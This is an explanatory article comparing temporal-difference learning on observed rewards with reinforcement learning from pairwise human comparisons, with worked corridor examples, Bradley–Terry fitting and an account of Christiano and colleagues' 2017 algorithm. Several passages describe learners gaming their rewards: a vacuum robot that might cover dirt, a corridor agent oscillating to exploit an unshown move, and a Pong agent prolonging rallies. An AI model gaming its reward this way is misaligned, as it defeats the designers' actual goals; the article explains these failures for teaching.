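# Learning from pairwise human comparisons and temporal-difference learning from observed rewards

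## What are the two methods, and in what ways do they differ?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning and learning from pairwise comparisons both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a learner tries actions in an environment and uses feedback to adjust its behaviour. In TD learning, the learner receives a number, called a reward, after every step and uses it to correct its predictions of future rewards. In learning from comparisons, a person watches two short recordings of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner usually infers a scoring rule that would explain many such choices, then looks for behaviour that scores well.

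TD learning is much older than preference-based reinforcement learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program used a form of it in 1959, but nobody had a theory of why it worked until Sutton isolated the idea and proved the first formal results about it in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) dates preference-based reinforcement learning to 2011, when two groups introduced it independently. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks, on video games and simulated robots. Most people now know the approach as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although that name also covers feedback other than comparisons.

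### A robot in a corridor

A robot stands in a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a wall to the left of A and the exit to the right of C. The square it stands on is its *state*. In each state it has two *actions*, left and right (going left from A bumps it against the wall). Its *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go right" or "toss a coin".

A *reward* is a number that measures how good one step was. Suppose the designer gives 1 for the step through the exit and 0 for every other step. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a stretch of behaviour. With a plain sum, the robot earns 1 whether it leaves immediately or after an hour, so it has no reason to hurry. Designers therefore usually add a *discount factor*, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward for each step it is delayed. With γ at 0.9, leaving on the next step is worth 1,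 leaving one step later is worth 0.9, and leaving two steps later is worth 0.81.

The *value function*, V, is the learner's estimate of the return to expect from each state. For the policy "always go right", the correct values are 0.81 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. For the coin-tossing policy they are lower, at about 0.429, 0.524 and 0.736. The corridor and the rewards are the same in both cases, but the values differ because a value is a prediction of what a particular policy will earn from that state onward. This is also why moving from B to C can be worthwhile even though the step earns no reward, since C has a higher value than B.

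A finer-grained version, Q, is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. For the coin-tosser in C, going right has a Q of 1 and going left has a Q of about 0.472. An action's *advantage* is its Q minus the state's V, so going right from C has an advantage of about 0.264.

Such a set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a rule for where to start, a discount factor and a reward function. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Learning from comparisons keeps nearly all of this but drops the reward function. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth and Fürnkranz replace it with an "at least as good as" relation between stretches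 of behaviour.

### An equation and an inequality

TD learning looks for values that satisfy an equation. If the robot moves from state s to state s′ and observes reward r, then

V(s) − γV(s′) = r, on average.

The equation holds only on average, as the coin-tosser in square C shows. Half the time it steps out and observes a reward of 1. The exit has value 0, since no reward follows it, so the left side of the equation is 0.736. The other half of the time it steps back to B and observes a reward of 0, and the left side is 0.736 − 0.9 × 0.524, or about 0.264. The left side doesn't equal the reward on either step, but both average 0.5. The mismatch on a single step, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the *TD error*. Here it is +0.264 when the coin-tosser steps out and −0.264 when it steps back. TD learning starts from arbitrary estimates and shifts V(s) by a fraction of the TD error after every step, so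 estimates keep moving if their TD errors don't average zero.

In learning from comparisons, the learner looks for scores that satisfy an inequality:

score(preferred clip) > score(other clip).

A *clip* is a short recording of behaviour, one or two seconds long in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. For example, a person might be shown one clip of the robot going from B to C and out, and another of it going from B to A and back to B, and pick the first. If the learner scores a clip by adding up the rewards it infers for each step, the first clip must now score higher. Wirth and Fürnkranz describe one early method that treats each preference as a constraint of this kind on the scoring function. Because people make mistakes, most methods don't require the preferred clip to score higher every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice, the chance that a person prefers a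 clip rises with how far its score exceeds the other clip's.

### Two differences at once

The equation and the inequality differ in two ways, and either difference could exist without the other, so the methods are less opposed than this comparison suggests.

One difference is the kind of feedback, since the TD learner gets numerical rewards and the other learner gets an ordering of clips. An ordering arguably carries less information. Anyone who has the rewards can work out which clip has the larger sum, a point made in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023). A reward also applies to a single step, whereas a preference applies to a whole sequence. Wirth and Fürnkranz note that the preference need not hold for any part of the sequence, because the steps left out may have decided it. For example, a person who prefers the clip ending at the exit has not indicated which of its two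 steps deserves the credit.

The main reason to accept the poorer feedback from comparisons is that reward functions are often hard to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and might therefore cover the dirt up. It also mentions cancer treatment, where a patient's death should count as infinitely bad. Standard algorithms can't handle an infinite penalty, so the designer has to pick a finite number and accept the trade-off it implies. A person comparing two treatment histories doesn't have to pick a number. Christiano and colleagues also found that in some domains people compare clips more easily than they give absolute scores.

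The environment usually supplies the numbers and a person the ordering, but people can also give numbers and machines can make comparisons. Christiano and colleagues ran some of their experiments with a program that picked whichever clip had the higher true reward. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, judges scenes of a simulated robot arm at work.

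The other difference is the target, the value towards which the learner corrects its guess. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* gives the example of a commuter predicting the drive home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects 15 more minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects another 10. The drive from the highway ends up taking 23 minutes. *Monte Carlo* learning uses only complete, observed returns, so it waits until the driver is home and then corrects the 15 towards 23. TD learning corrects the 15 towards 20 while the driver is still behind the truck, adding the 10 minutes observed to the 10 predicted. Researchers call learning from a target that includes one of the learner's own estimates *bootstrapping*.

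Both drivers get the same feedback, minutes on a clock, so this difference has nothing to do with people or preferences. Sutton's simplest TD rule differs from the ordinary rule for learning from known outcomes only in using the next prediction in place of the outcome. The difference disappears when the truth about a prediction is revealed all at once, one step later. There is then no intermediate prediction to learn from, and Sutton points out that TD methods cannot be distinguished from ordinary supervised learning, which is learning from examples with the right answer attached. For example, someone predicting on Monday whether it will rain on Saturday can bootstrap on Tuesday's forecast, but someone predicting on Monday whether it will rain on Tuesday has no forecast in between to use.

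A human comparison is a label from outside the learner, in the same sense as the driver's 23 minutes. The person's verdict is stored in a database and doesn't change when the learner's estimates do.

### Four combinations

Crossing the two differences gives four cases, and each of them exists.

| | **Target: the learner's own next estimate** | **Target: an outside label** |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback: numbers, usually from the environment** | TD learning. The robot corrects V(B) towards the reward just observed plus γV(C). | Monte Carlo learning from complete returns. The robot waits until it is out, then corrects V(B) towards the return it actually got. |
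| **Feedback: an ordering, usually from a person** | A reward model fitted to comparisons, then optimised with a critic. The robot infers rewards from the person's choices and learns values from those. | A policy fitted directly to comparisons. The robot makes the moves in preferred clips more likely, with no rewards or values in between. |

The bottom left cell holds a method with two stages, and only the second bootstraps. In the first stage, the learner fits a *reward model*, a function that gives a numeric reward to behaviour, using the person's choices as labels. In the second, it treats the model's output as if the environment had supplied it. It can then use ordinary reinforcement learning, including a *critic*, a learned value function that evaluates the policy's actions during training. In the generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues set out, each round collects some comparisons,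 updates the reward model, generates new behaviour, and then updates both the policy and the critic using the learned rewards. Christiano and colleagues did this on Atari games with an algorithm called advantage actor-critic. A critic can also learn from complete returns, which moves the method closer to the right-hand column, so the table's divisions are not strict.

When the methods are joined this way, new comparisons keep changing the reward model, so the critic is learning to predict a quantity whose definition isn't fixed. Plain TD learning avoids this problem, as in the corridor, where the reward for leaving is always 1. Christiano and colleagues chose their reinforcement learning algorithms partly for how well they cope with a changing reward function.

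A reward model and a critic both take in behaviour and output a number, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes them by what they predict. For a language model, the reward model scores a whole answer, while the value function estimates how much reward remains from a given point in it. When the robot stops tossing coins and starts going right every time, the reward for each step stays the same, but the value of square A nearly doubles, from 0.429 to 0.81. A critic therefore has to be updated when the policy changes, while a reward model in principle does not, although new behaviour may expose places where it is wrong.

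In the bottom right cell, the learner skips the reward model. For a single preference, Wirth and colleagues define the aim as choosing the policy that maximises the probability of producing the preferred sequence minus the probability of producing the other. Starting from B, the coin-tossing policy produces each of the two clips above with probability one quarter, so the difference is zero. "Always go right" always produces the first clip, which is the preferred one, and never the second, so the difference is one. The learner can get from one policy to the other without estimating what any step is worth. Wirth and colleagues also list an in-between route, in which the learner models which of two sequences the person would prefer and derives a policy from those predictions. Kaufmann and colleagues note that hardly anyone used direct fitting for a long time. It came back with language models,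 where the best-known version is direct preference optimisation.

The distinctions in the table also matter when interpreting experiments. Christiano and colleagues compared an Atari agent trained on human comparisons with one trained on the game's real score. Both agents had a critic, so the experiment tested the feedback. An experiment that compares TD with Monte Carlo learning on the same rewards tests the target. Neither experiment provides much evidence about the other question. Comparing TD learning on observed rewards with a policy fitted directly to human comparisons would change both the feedback and the target, so it would be unclear which caused any difference in the results.

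## How does temporal-difference learning turn observed rewards into values?

The simplest form of TD learning, called TD(0), corrects the estimate for a state by this rule:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the state the learner has left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it observed on the way. The part in square brackets is the TD error, the gap between the target, r + γV(s′), and the old estimate. The *step size*, α, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets what fraction of this gap the update closes, so an α of 0.1 moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the target, and an α of 1 replaces it with the target. At the end of an episode (one run from start to finish), V(s′) is 0, as it was for the corridor's exit.

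The learner doesn't have to store the episode or know the probabilities of moving between states.

### A reward moves back one state per episode

Suppose every episode goes from state s1 to state s2 and then ends. The step out of s1 earns a reward of 0, and the step out of s2 earns a reward of 1. With γ = 1, the correct value of both states is 1. Both value estimates start at 0, and α = 0.5.

In the first episode, the step out of s1 has a TD error of 0 + 0 − 0, so V(s1) stays at 0. The step out of s2 has a TD error of 1 + 0 − 0, so V(s2) rises to 0.5. In the second episode, the reward for leaving s1 is again 0, but V(s2) is now 0.5. The TD error is therefore 0 + 0.5 − 0, and V(s1) rises to 0.25.

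| | **V(s1)** | **V(s2)** |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

V(s1) rises only because V(s2) rose in the episode before. In a chain of 100 states, the first state's estimate wouldn't move until the hundredth episode. Sutton noticed this delay and suggested working through each stored episode backwards, so that the reward reaches the first state in one pass. The learner then has to wait for the episode to end, so it can't update its estimates along the way, which is one of the main conveniences of temporal-difference learning.

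A Monte Carlo learner does better here. The complete return from both states is 1 in every episode, so both estimates are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after successive episodes.

### Bias and variance

The complete return does better in that example because nothing in the example is random. In the three-square corridor, where the robot tosses a coin at every step, the TD target has much lower *variance*, so the learner needs fewer episodes to average out the noise. Starting from square A, the robot may leave in three steps or take thirty, so the discounted return varies, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 around the correct value of 0.429. The TD target from A depends on a single coin toss. Once the estimates for A and B are right, the target is either 0.9 × 0.429 or 0.9 × 0.524, with a standard deviation of about 0.04.

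The disadvantage of the TD target is *bias*, an error that averaging doesn't remove. If the estimates for A and B are still 0, the TD target from A is 0 whichever way the coin falls. The complete return is unbiased because its average is the correct value regardless of the learner's current estimates.

Sutton illustrates this trade-off with a board game. A player knows from long experience that one position loses 90% of the time. The player then reaches a new position, moves from it into the known bad one, and wins anyway. A Monte Carlo learner moves its estimate for the new position towards a 100% chance of winning. A TD learner moves it towards 10%, which is more sensible because the player won by luck after reaching the bad position. The argument depends on the 10% being accurate. Sutton concedes that the earlier estimate will always contain errors and that such an example can't show how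 much they matter.

### TD(λ)

TD(λ), which Sutton introduced in the same paper, allows methods between the two extremes. Each TD error corrects the value of the latest state and, more weakly, the values of the states before it. A state visited k steps earlier gets λ^k of the correction, or (γλ)^k with discounting, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The learner can make these corrections as it goes by keeping a trace for each state, which rises when the learner visits the state and shrinks at every later step.

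When λ is 0.5 in the two-state example, the TD error of 1 at the end of the first episode raises both V(s2), by 0.5, and V(s1), by 0.25. When λ is 0, the method is TD(0). When λ is 1, it makes the same total corrections per episode as learning from the final outcome, at least for the linear predictors that Sutton analysed. A related compromise is the *n-step return*, which adds n observed rewards to an estimate of the rest.

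Sutton tested seven values of λ on a random walk over five states, with 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing, λ = 0 gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest, even though λ = 1 minimises the error on the training walks. Sutton argued that TD(0) converges to the values that would be correct if the transition frequencies in the data were the true ones, and that these values predict new walks better. When he presented each set only once, the best λ was about 0.3, because TD(0) was slow to carry the outcome back to earlier states.

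### Q-learning

So far the learner has only evaluated a policy. To improve one, it can learn a value for each action in each state and then choose the action with the highest value. Christopher Watkins introduced the best-known method of this kind, Q-learning, in 1989. Its rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where a is the action the learner took and the maximum runs over every action b available in s′. The target assumes that the learner will act as well as it can from s′ onward, whatever it really does next.

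A coin-tossing robot in the corridor can therefore learn that going right is worth 1 from C, 0.9 from B and 0.81 from A. These are the values of "always go right", a policy it has not followed. Learning about one policy from the behaviour of another is called *off-policy* learning. TD(0) as described above is *on-policy*, because it estimates the values of the policy that generates the data. Off-policy learning lets a learner reuse old data or data from someone else, but it causes problems once the learner can no longer keep a separate value for each state.

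### When the estimates converge

Temporal-difference learning has convergence guarantees when it stores a separate number for each state, or for each state and action. Sutton proved that TD(0) converges on average to the correct values if every episode eventually ends and the step size is small enough. The convergence is only on average because, with a constant step size, individual estimates keep changing in response to the latest outcomes.

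Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the values of the best policy, under these conditions:

- The learner stores its values in a table.
- The rewards are bounded, and their average depends only on the state and the action. The same goes for the probabilities of the next state.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
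- For each state and action, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.
- The discount factor is below 1. The proof also extends to undiscounted tasks that are certain to end.

The condition on step sizes requires them to shrink, but not too fast. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy it. Steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on shrink too fast, because they add up to only 1 and the estimate may stall before it reaches the right value. With a constant step of 0.5, half of each new estimate always comes from the latest target. This did no harm in the two-state example only because the rewards there had no noise.

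Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee finding the best policy without trying everything infinitely often. In practice, as Tesauro (1992) observed in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, a realistic problem has too many states to store in a table, let alone visit repeatedly. He instead trained a neural network to estimate values in backgammon, which led to the program TD-Gammon. Such a network is a *function approximator*. It computes values from a limited set of adjustable weights, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

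The simplest approximators represent a state's value as a weighted sum of fixed features. For these, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that on-policy TD(λ) converges with probability 1 for any λ, given suitably shrinking step sizes. They also proved that the final error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest error that any choice of weights could achieve. With γ at 0.99, that factor is 1 for λ = 1 and 100 for λ = 0. This is a worst case, and they acknowledge that many experiments found faster learning with λ below 1, but it shows how a small approximation error can grow when the learner bootstraps over a long stretch.

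### Divergence

The guarantee no longer holds when the data come from a different policy. Researchers call the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data the *deadly triad*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) illustrates it with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to itself, and γ is 0.99. Every reward is 0, so the correct value of both states is 0.

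Suppose the learner has a single weight, θ, and estimates the value of state 1 as θ and state 2 as 2θ. Both estimates would be correct if θ were 0. If θ starts at 1, a step from state 1 to state 2 has a TD error of 0 + 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98, so the learner raises θ. This raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much as the estimate for state 1, so the gap between the target and the state 1 estimate grows. A step from state 2 to itself has a TD error of 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02, which lowers θ only slightly.

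Whether θ shrinks or grows depends on how often the learner updates each state. An on-policy learner leaves state 1 once and then stays in state 2 forever, so θ shrinks towards 0. If the learner instead draws the two states equally often from a stored dataset, the increases from state 1 outweigh the decreases from state 2, and θ grows. With α at 0.1, θ reaches about 7,700 after a hundred updates of each state. In this example, the estimates diverge whenever more than about 4% of the updates come from state 1.

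Storing each state's value separately in a table would prevent the problem, because correcting the value of state 1 would not change the value of state 2. Using complete returns as targets, which are always 0 here, would also prevent it.

Baird published the standard counterexample, a larger one, in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it as a star of six states, in which five outer states lead to one inner state under the policy the learner is evaluating. All six states appear equally often in the data, and the weights grow without limit. Baird also proposed a remedy, the residual-gradient method, which converges, but to a different answer from ordinary TD learning.

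Two of the three ingredients can be unsafe together, although the survey says that any two are safe. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a case in which TD(0) diverges on-policy with a nonlinear approximator. They called the approximator "somewhat contrived" and left open whether ordinary neural networks could behave the same way. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, recommends on-policy training as the safer choice but also cites an example of on-policy divergence.

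Deep Q-learning, which estimates Q with a neural network, combines all three ingredients. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, presents two ideas for keeping it stable. *Experience replay* stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. A *target network* is a copy of the value network that changes more slowly and supplies the estimate for the next state, so the target doesn't jump with every update. Both make divergence less likely in practice, but convergence is still not guaranteed because all three ingredients remain.

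### Over-estimation

Another weakness of Q-learning is that the maximum in its target tends to inflate its value estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and the learner's estimate of each is independently wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages 0.998. The learner uses this inflated number as the value of the next state, so the error spreads to earlier states.

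In a table, this error fades as the estimates settle, so it doesn't contradict the convergence proof. A neural network always has some approximation error, so taking the maximum keeps favoring overestimated actions. The usual remedy, *double Q-learning*, keeps two sets of estimates learned from different samples. It chooses the action with the highest estimate in one set and takes that action's value from the other. If the two sets' errors are independent, an action that looks good by luck in one set gets an average value of 0 from the other. Double DQN applies this method to deep Q-learning.

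Over-estimation does the most damage when it is uneven, since raising every action's value by the same amount doesn't change which one the learner picks. To choose well, the learner only needs to rank the actions correctly. Tesauro illustrates this with two moves whose true chances of winning are 0.846 and 0.840. A network that estimates them at 0.842 and 0.843 is very accurate but picks the worse move, while one that estimates them at 0.719 and 0.621 picks the better move despite much larger errors. TD learning ranks actions by their estimated values, so when two actions are close, small errors can reverse their order.

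### Do more data and bigger networks help?

Recent work suggests that for long tasks they often don't. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the learner has only a fixed dataset and can't try actions itself. They used four difficult simulated robot tasks, such as moving a set of cubes or walking a humanoid through a giant maze, and datasets of up to a billion steps, about a thousand times the usual size. All four standard methods they tested failed completely on the hardest cube task. Enlarging one method's networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, improved its performance on some tasks, but it still didn't master them.

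TD learning didn't cause all of this, because one of the four methods was pure imitation and another learned values without TD. To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Park and colleagues built a simpler task, a combination lock of 256 to 4,096 states in a row. The right action in each state moves the learner forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary one-step deep Q-learning with a version that adds up 64 observed rewards before it bootstraps.

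The one-step learner got worse faster than the other as the lock got longer. The two learners had similar TD errors, but the one-step learner's values were much further from the true ones, and the gap grew with distance from the goal. A low TD error means only that neighbouring estimates are consistent. If each bootstrapped target were too high by 0.01, the error would add up to about 41 over 4,096 one-step updates, but to only 0.64 over 64 updates of 64 steps each. Larger networks and slower learning rates made little difference. Park and colleagues accept that some untested setting might make the one-step learner work, though perhaps not a practical one.

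N-step returns substantially improved results on many of the robot tasks. The hardest cube task also needed a policy that first chooses a subgoal and then the actions to reach it. Only a method that combined both changes made real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them. Using n-step returns also means assuming that the recorded behaviour is close to the best available over each short stretch, because the learner counts rewards that came from the recorded choices rather than its own.

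*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) provides similar evidence from two simulated robot tasks. Larger batches of separate steps didn't reliably improve TD learning, whereas the paper's method improved consistently as it trained on longer unbroken segments. Two tasks are limited evidence, but together with the combination lock they suggest that the problem is more the number of times a learner bootstraps than the amount of data it has.

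Both of the older failures remain, but researchers have workable defences against them. The build-up of error over long tasks looks like the harder problem at scale. The lock experiment measured error in either direction from the true values, so it doesn't show how much of that build-up is over-estimation.

### What TD learning assumes about the reward

All of these failures can happen even when the rewards are perfectly accurate. TD learning also relies on assumptions about the rewards, which matter when comparing it with learning from human judgements.

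1. The reward is a number. The update adds it to one estimate and subtracts another, so a bare "better" or "worse" gives the learner nothing to put in the place of r.

2. The scale stays constant. Doubling every reward from the start would double every value and change no decision. If the designer doubled the rewards halfway through training, however, the learner would be mixing old estimates with new ones, and might favour an action only because it had tried that action more recently.

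3. Rewards add up over time. Suppose a passenger scores a taxi ride minute by minute. One terrifying swerve costs 5 points, and ten slightly bumpy minutes cost 1 point each. The sum favours the ride with the swerve, but a passenger who judges a ride by its worst moment would choose the bumpy one.

4. The average reward depends only on the present state and action. Sutton shows what can go wrong by changing his board-game example. If the bad position always wins when the player reaches it from the new position, TD learning will undervalue the new position, because it judges the bad one by its overall record. The designer can add the relevant history to the description of the state, but Tesauro warns that this may make the state so large and complex that learning works poorly.

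5. A reward is available at every step. A reward of 0 counts as an observation, and it means that nothing good or bad happened. A missing reward is different. If a sensor fails for an hour and the designer fills the gap with zeros, the learner will treat that hour as uneventful.

6. The reward is the thing to be maximised. Watkins and Dayan define the best policy as the one with the highest expected discounted reward, and the update contains no other standard. A false reading from a broken sensor changes the values in the same way as a true one. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward by covering up the dirt has learned its task correctly.

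## How are comparisons turned into something a learner can optimise?

Temporal-difference learning needs a reward for every step, so a learner that has only comparisons usually infers the rewards first. Each comparison requires the inferred rewards in the preferred clip to add up to more than those in the other clip.

In the corridor example, the person preferred the clip ending at the exit to the one where the robot went from B to A and back. Going right from B and then right from C must therefore earn more in total than going left from B and then right from A. A reward of 1 for leaving and 0 for everything else satisfies this, but so do infinitely many other sets of rewards.

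Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, used only orderings, partly to avoid arbitrary numbers such as the −60 that one cancer study had assigned to a patient's death. Their framework allows some pairs to be incomparable and learns to rank the actions in each state. Most later methods still used a sum of rewards, because it let them reuse existing reinforcement learning algorithms.

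### When people contradict themselves

The inequalities can all hold only if the answers are consistent. Suppose 100 people compare clips A and B, and 73 choose A and 27 choose B. A's score must then be both higher and lower than B's, so no set of rewards fits. The same happens if one person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

If no clip appears twice, a flexible learner may be able to satisfy every constraint, including those that came from mistakes. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, accepted that an expert's rankings would be noisy but still expected some scoring rule to fit them all, because their method described behaviour with far more features than it had rankings.

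Their method also softened the constraints. The preferred behaviour should score at least 1 more than the other, but each comparison can fall short, and the method keeps the total shortfall small. Contradictory comparisons no longer make the problem unsolvable, but the scores don't reflect how large the majority was. The total shortfall is smallest when A scores exactly 1 more than B, whether A wins the vote by 73 to 27 or by 99 to 1.

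### From constraints to probabilities

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, replaces each constraint with a probability. If S(A) is the sum of the rewards in clip A, then

P(A beats B) = exp S(A) / [exp S(A) + exp S(B)] = 1 / (1 + exp[−(S(A) − S(B))]).

The predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring option depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

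Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B beats C in 73 of 100. A 73% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 0.995. The fitted scores are about 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, although adding the same constant to all three would give an equally good fit. The gap between A and C is about 2, so the model predicts that A would beat C 88% of the time, even though nobody has compared them.

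This prediction can be wrong. If people compared A with C and chose A only 60 times out of 100, no scores would match all three results. The best fit would be a compromise that predicts about 61% for the first two pairs and 72% for the third.

### Fitting the scores

The learner looks for the rewards that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison it calculates

loss = −log P(the preferred clip beats the other),

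and it adjusts the rewards to reduce the total, known as the *cross-entropy loss*. If the model gave the person's choice a probability of 95%, the loss is 0.05. If it gave that choice 5%, the loss is 3.

The size of the adjustment comes from the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as a score changes. If P is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, the gradient is −(1 − P) for the preferred clip's score and +(1 − P) for the other clip's score. Reducing the loss therefore raises the preferred score and lowers the other in proportion to 1 − P, so more surprising choices cause larger adjustments. If the model gives A a 95% probability of winning, a vote for A moves the scores by 0.05 units, while a vote for B moves them by 0.95 units in the other direction.

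This also explains why the scores settle where they do. When the gap between A and B is 0.995, each of the 73 votes for A widens it by an amount proportional to 0.27, and each of the 27 votes for B narrows it by an amount proportional to 0.73. Since 73 × 0.27 and 27 × 0.73 both equal about 19.7, the votes cancel out and the gap stops changing.

If A had won all 100 comparisons, nothing would balance them and the gap would grow without limit. Designers therefore add a penalty for large weights. Christiano and colleagues held back part of the data to test each reward model, and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training data.

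When the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting it to the comparisons is logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on the differences between the two clips' features. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this connection in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*. When the reward is a neural network, the loss is the same, but the learner adjusts the network's weights instead of the feature weights.

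Because a clip's score is a sum, each comparison changes the reward of every step in a clip by the same amount. Suppose the robot's learner stores a separate reward for each action in each square, starts them all at 0, and uses a step size of 1. Each clip then has a 50% chance of winning. When the person picks the one that ends at the exit, the rewards for going right from B and from C rise to 0.5, and the rewards for going left from B and right from A fall to −0.5.

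### Acting, asking and fitting

The 2017 algorithm of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at the same time, each passing its results to the next.

In the first process, the policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it using the reward model's output. On Atari games, the algorithm's critic bootstraps as in ordinary TD learning, with the inferred reward r̂ in place of the observed one in the TD error:

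r̂ + γV(s′) − V(s).

For simulated robots, they used trust region policy optimisation, an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

The second process cuts clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person in pairs. The person can choose either clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and "can't tell" removes the pair from the data. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. People were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation.

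The clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds, or 25 steps, for Atari. People spent much of their time on shorter clips working out what was going on, while the time they needed to judge longer clips rose roughly linearly with length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips in this linear range. The learner gained more from each comparison when clips were longer, but less per frame.

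In the third process, the learner fits an ensemble of three reward models to all the choices so far, or to the latest 3,000 on Atari. It trains each model on a different random sample of these comparisons and averages the models' outputs. The formula also allows for some random answers.

The learner then shifts and rescales the inferred rewards so that they average zero and have a fixed spread. The comparisons don't determine where zero should be, and a fixed spread let Christiano and colleagues reuse algorithm settings that already worked with real rewards.

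They also had to hide some information from the learner. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling matters. They removed these early endings so that the learner had to learn from people that falling was bad. The documentation for an open-source version of the algorithm, imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, warns about the same problem. By default, the software stops with an error if episodes differ in length.

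### Why the processes run together

Collecting all the comparisons first, fitting the rewards once, and then training the policy would be simpler, but the corridor shows how this can fail. After the single comparison above, the fitted reward is 0.5 for going right from B or from C. It is still 0 for going left from C, because no clip has shown that move. Leaving from C therefore earns 0.5, while moving back and forth between C and B forever earns 0.5 on every second step, a discounted total of about 2.37 when γ is 0.9. A good reinforcement learner will therefore never leave the corridor.

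Suppose the person now sees a clip of this new behaviour, from C to B and back to C, and prefers the clip that ends at the exit. Both clips include going right from B, so that reward doesn't change. The reward for going right from C rises to 0.88, and the reward for going left from C falls to −0.38. Moving back and forth is now worth only 0.38, and the best policy is to go right every time. One comparison corrected the policy, but the person could make it only after the policy had started exploiting the gap in the rewards.

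When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training in Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They therefore kept asking for comparisons throughout training, but the number of questions people answered per step fell by about half as the agent's total number of steps doubled.

### Choosing which clips to compare

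People's time is limited, so many methods try to select the comparisons that will teach the learner most. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, predicted the person's choice with each of the three reward models, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the models give A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, at least one of them will be badly wrong whichever option the person chooses. If all three give A a 50% chance, their predictions don't differ, so the method skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

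Earlier methods selected each question more carefully, but on much smaller problems. Akrour and colleagues considered all the scoring rules that fitted the expert's rankings so far. They then looked for a new behaviour that would maximise the expected score of whichever was better, the new behaviour or the previous best. On two small tasks, about 15 rankings from a simulated expert were enough to match a method that had started with an expert demonstration.

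Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, estimated how likely each policy was to be the one the expert had in mind. One of their methods drew two likely policies, looked for a starting state from which they would behave differently, and showed the expert a short clip of each. In tests where the expert was also simulated, they found that choosing questions this way could be much more efficient than choosing them at random.

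The Bradley–Terry model implies a rule for choosing which pairs to compare. Liu and colleagues explain that a comparison is most informative when the two items have very different features and the outcome is hard to predict. For a given difference in features, the information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that one item wins. This product is 0.25 when both items are equally likely to win, but less than 0.05 when one has a 95% chance of winning.

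*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) challenges the second half of this rule because people answer ambiguous comparisons unreliably. Its method models how confidently people will answer and constructs new pairs that should be informative and easy to answer, instead of searching through a fixed collection.

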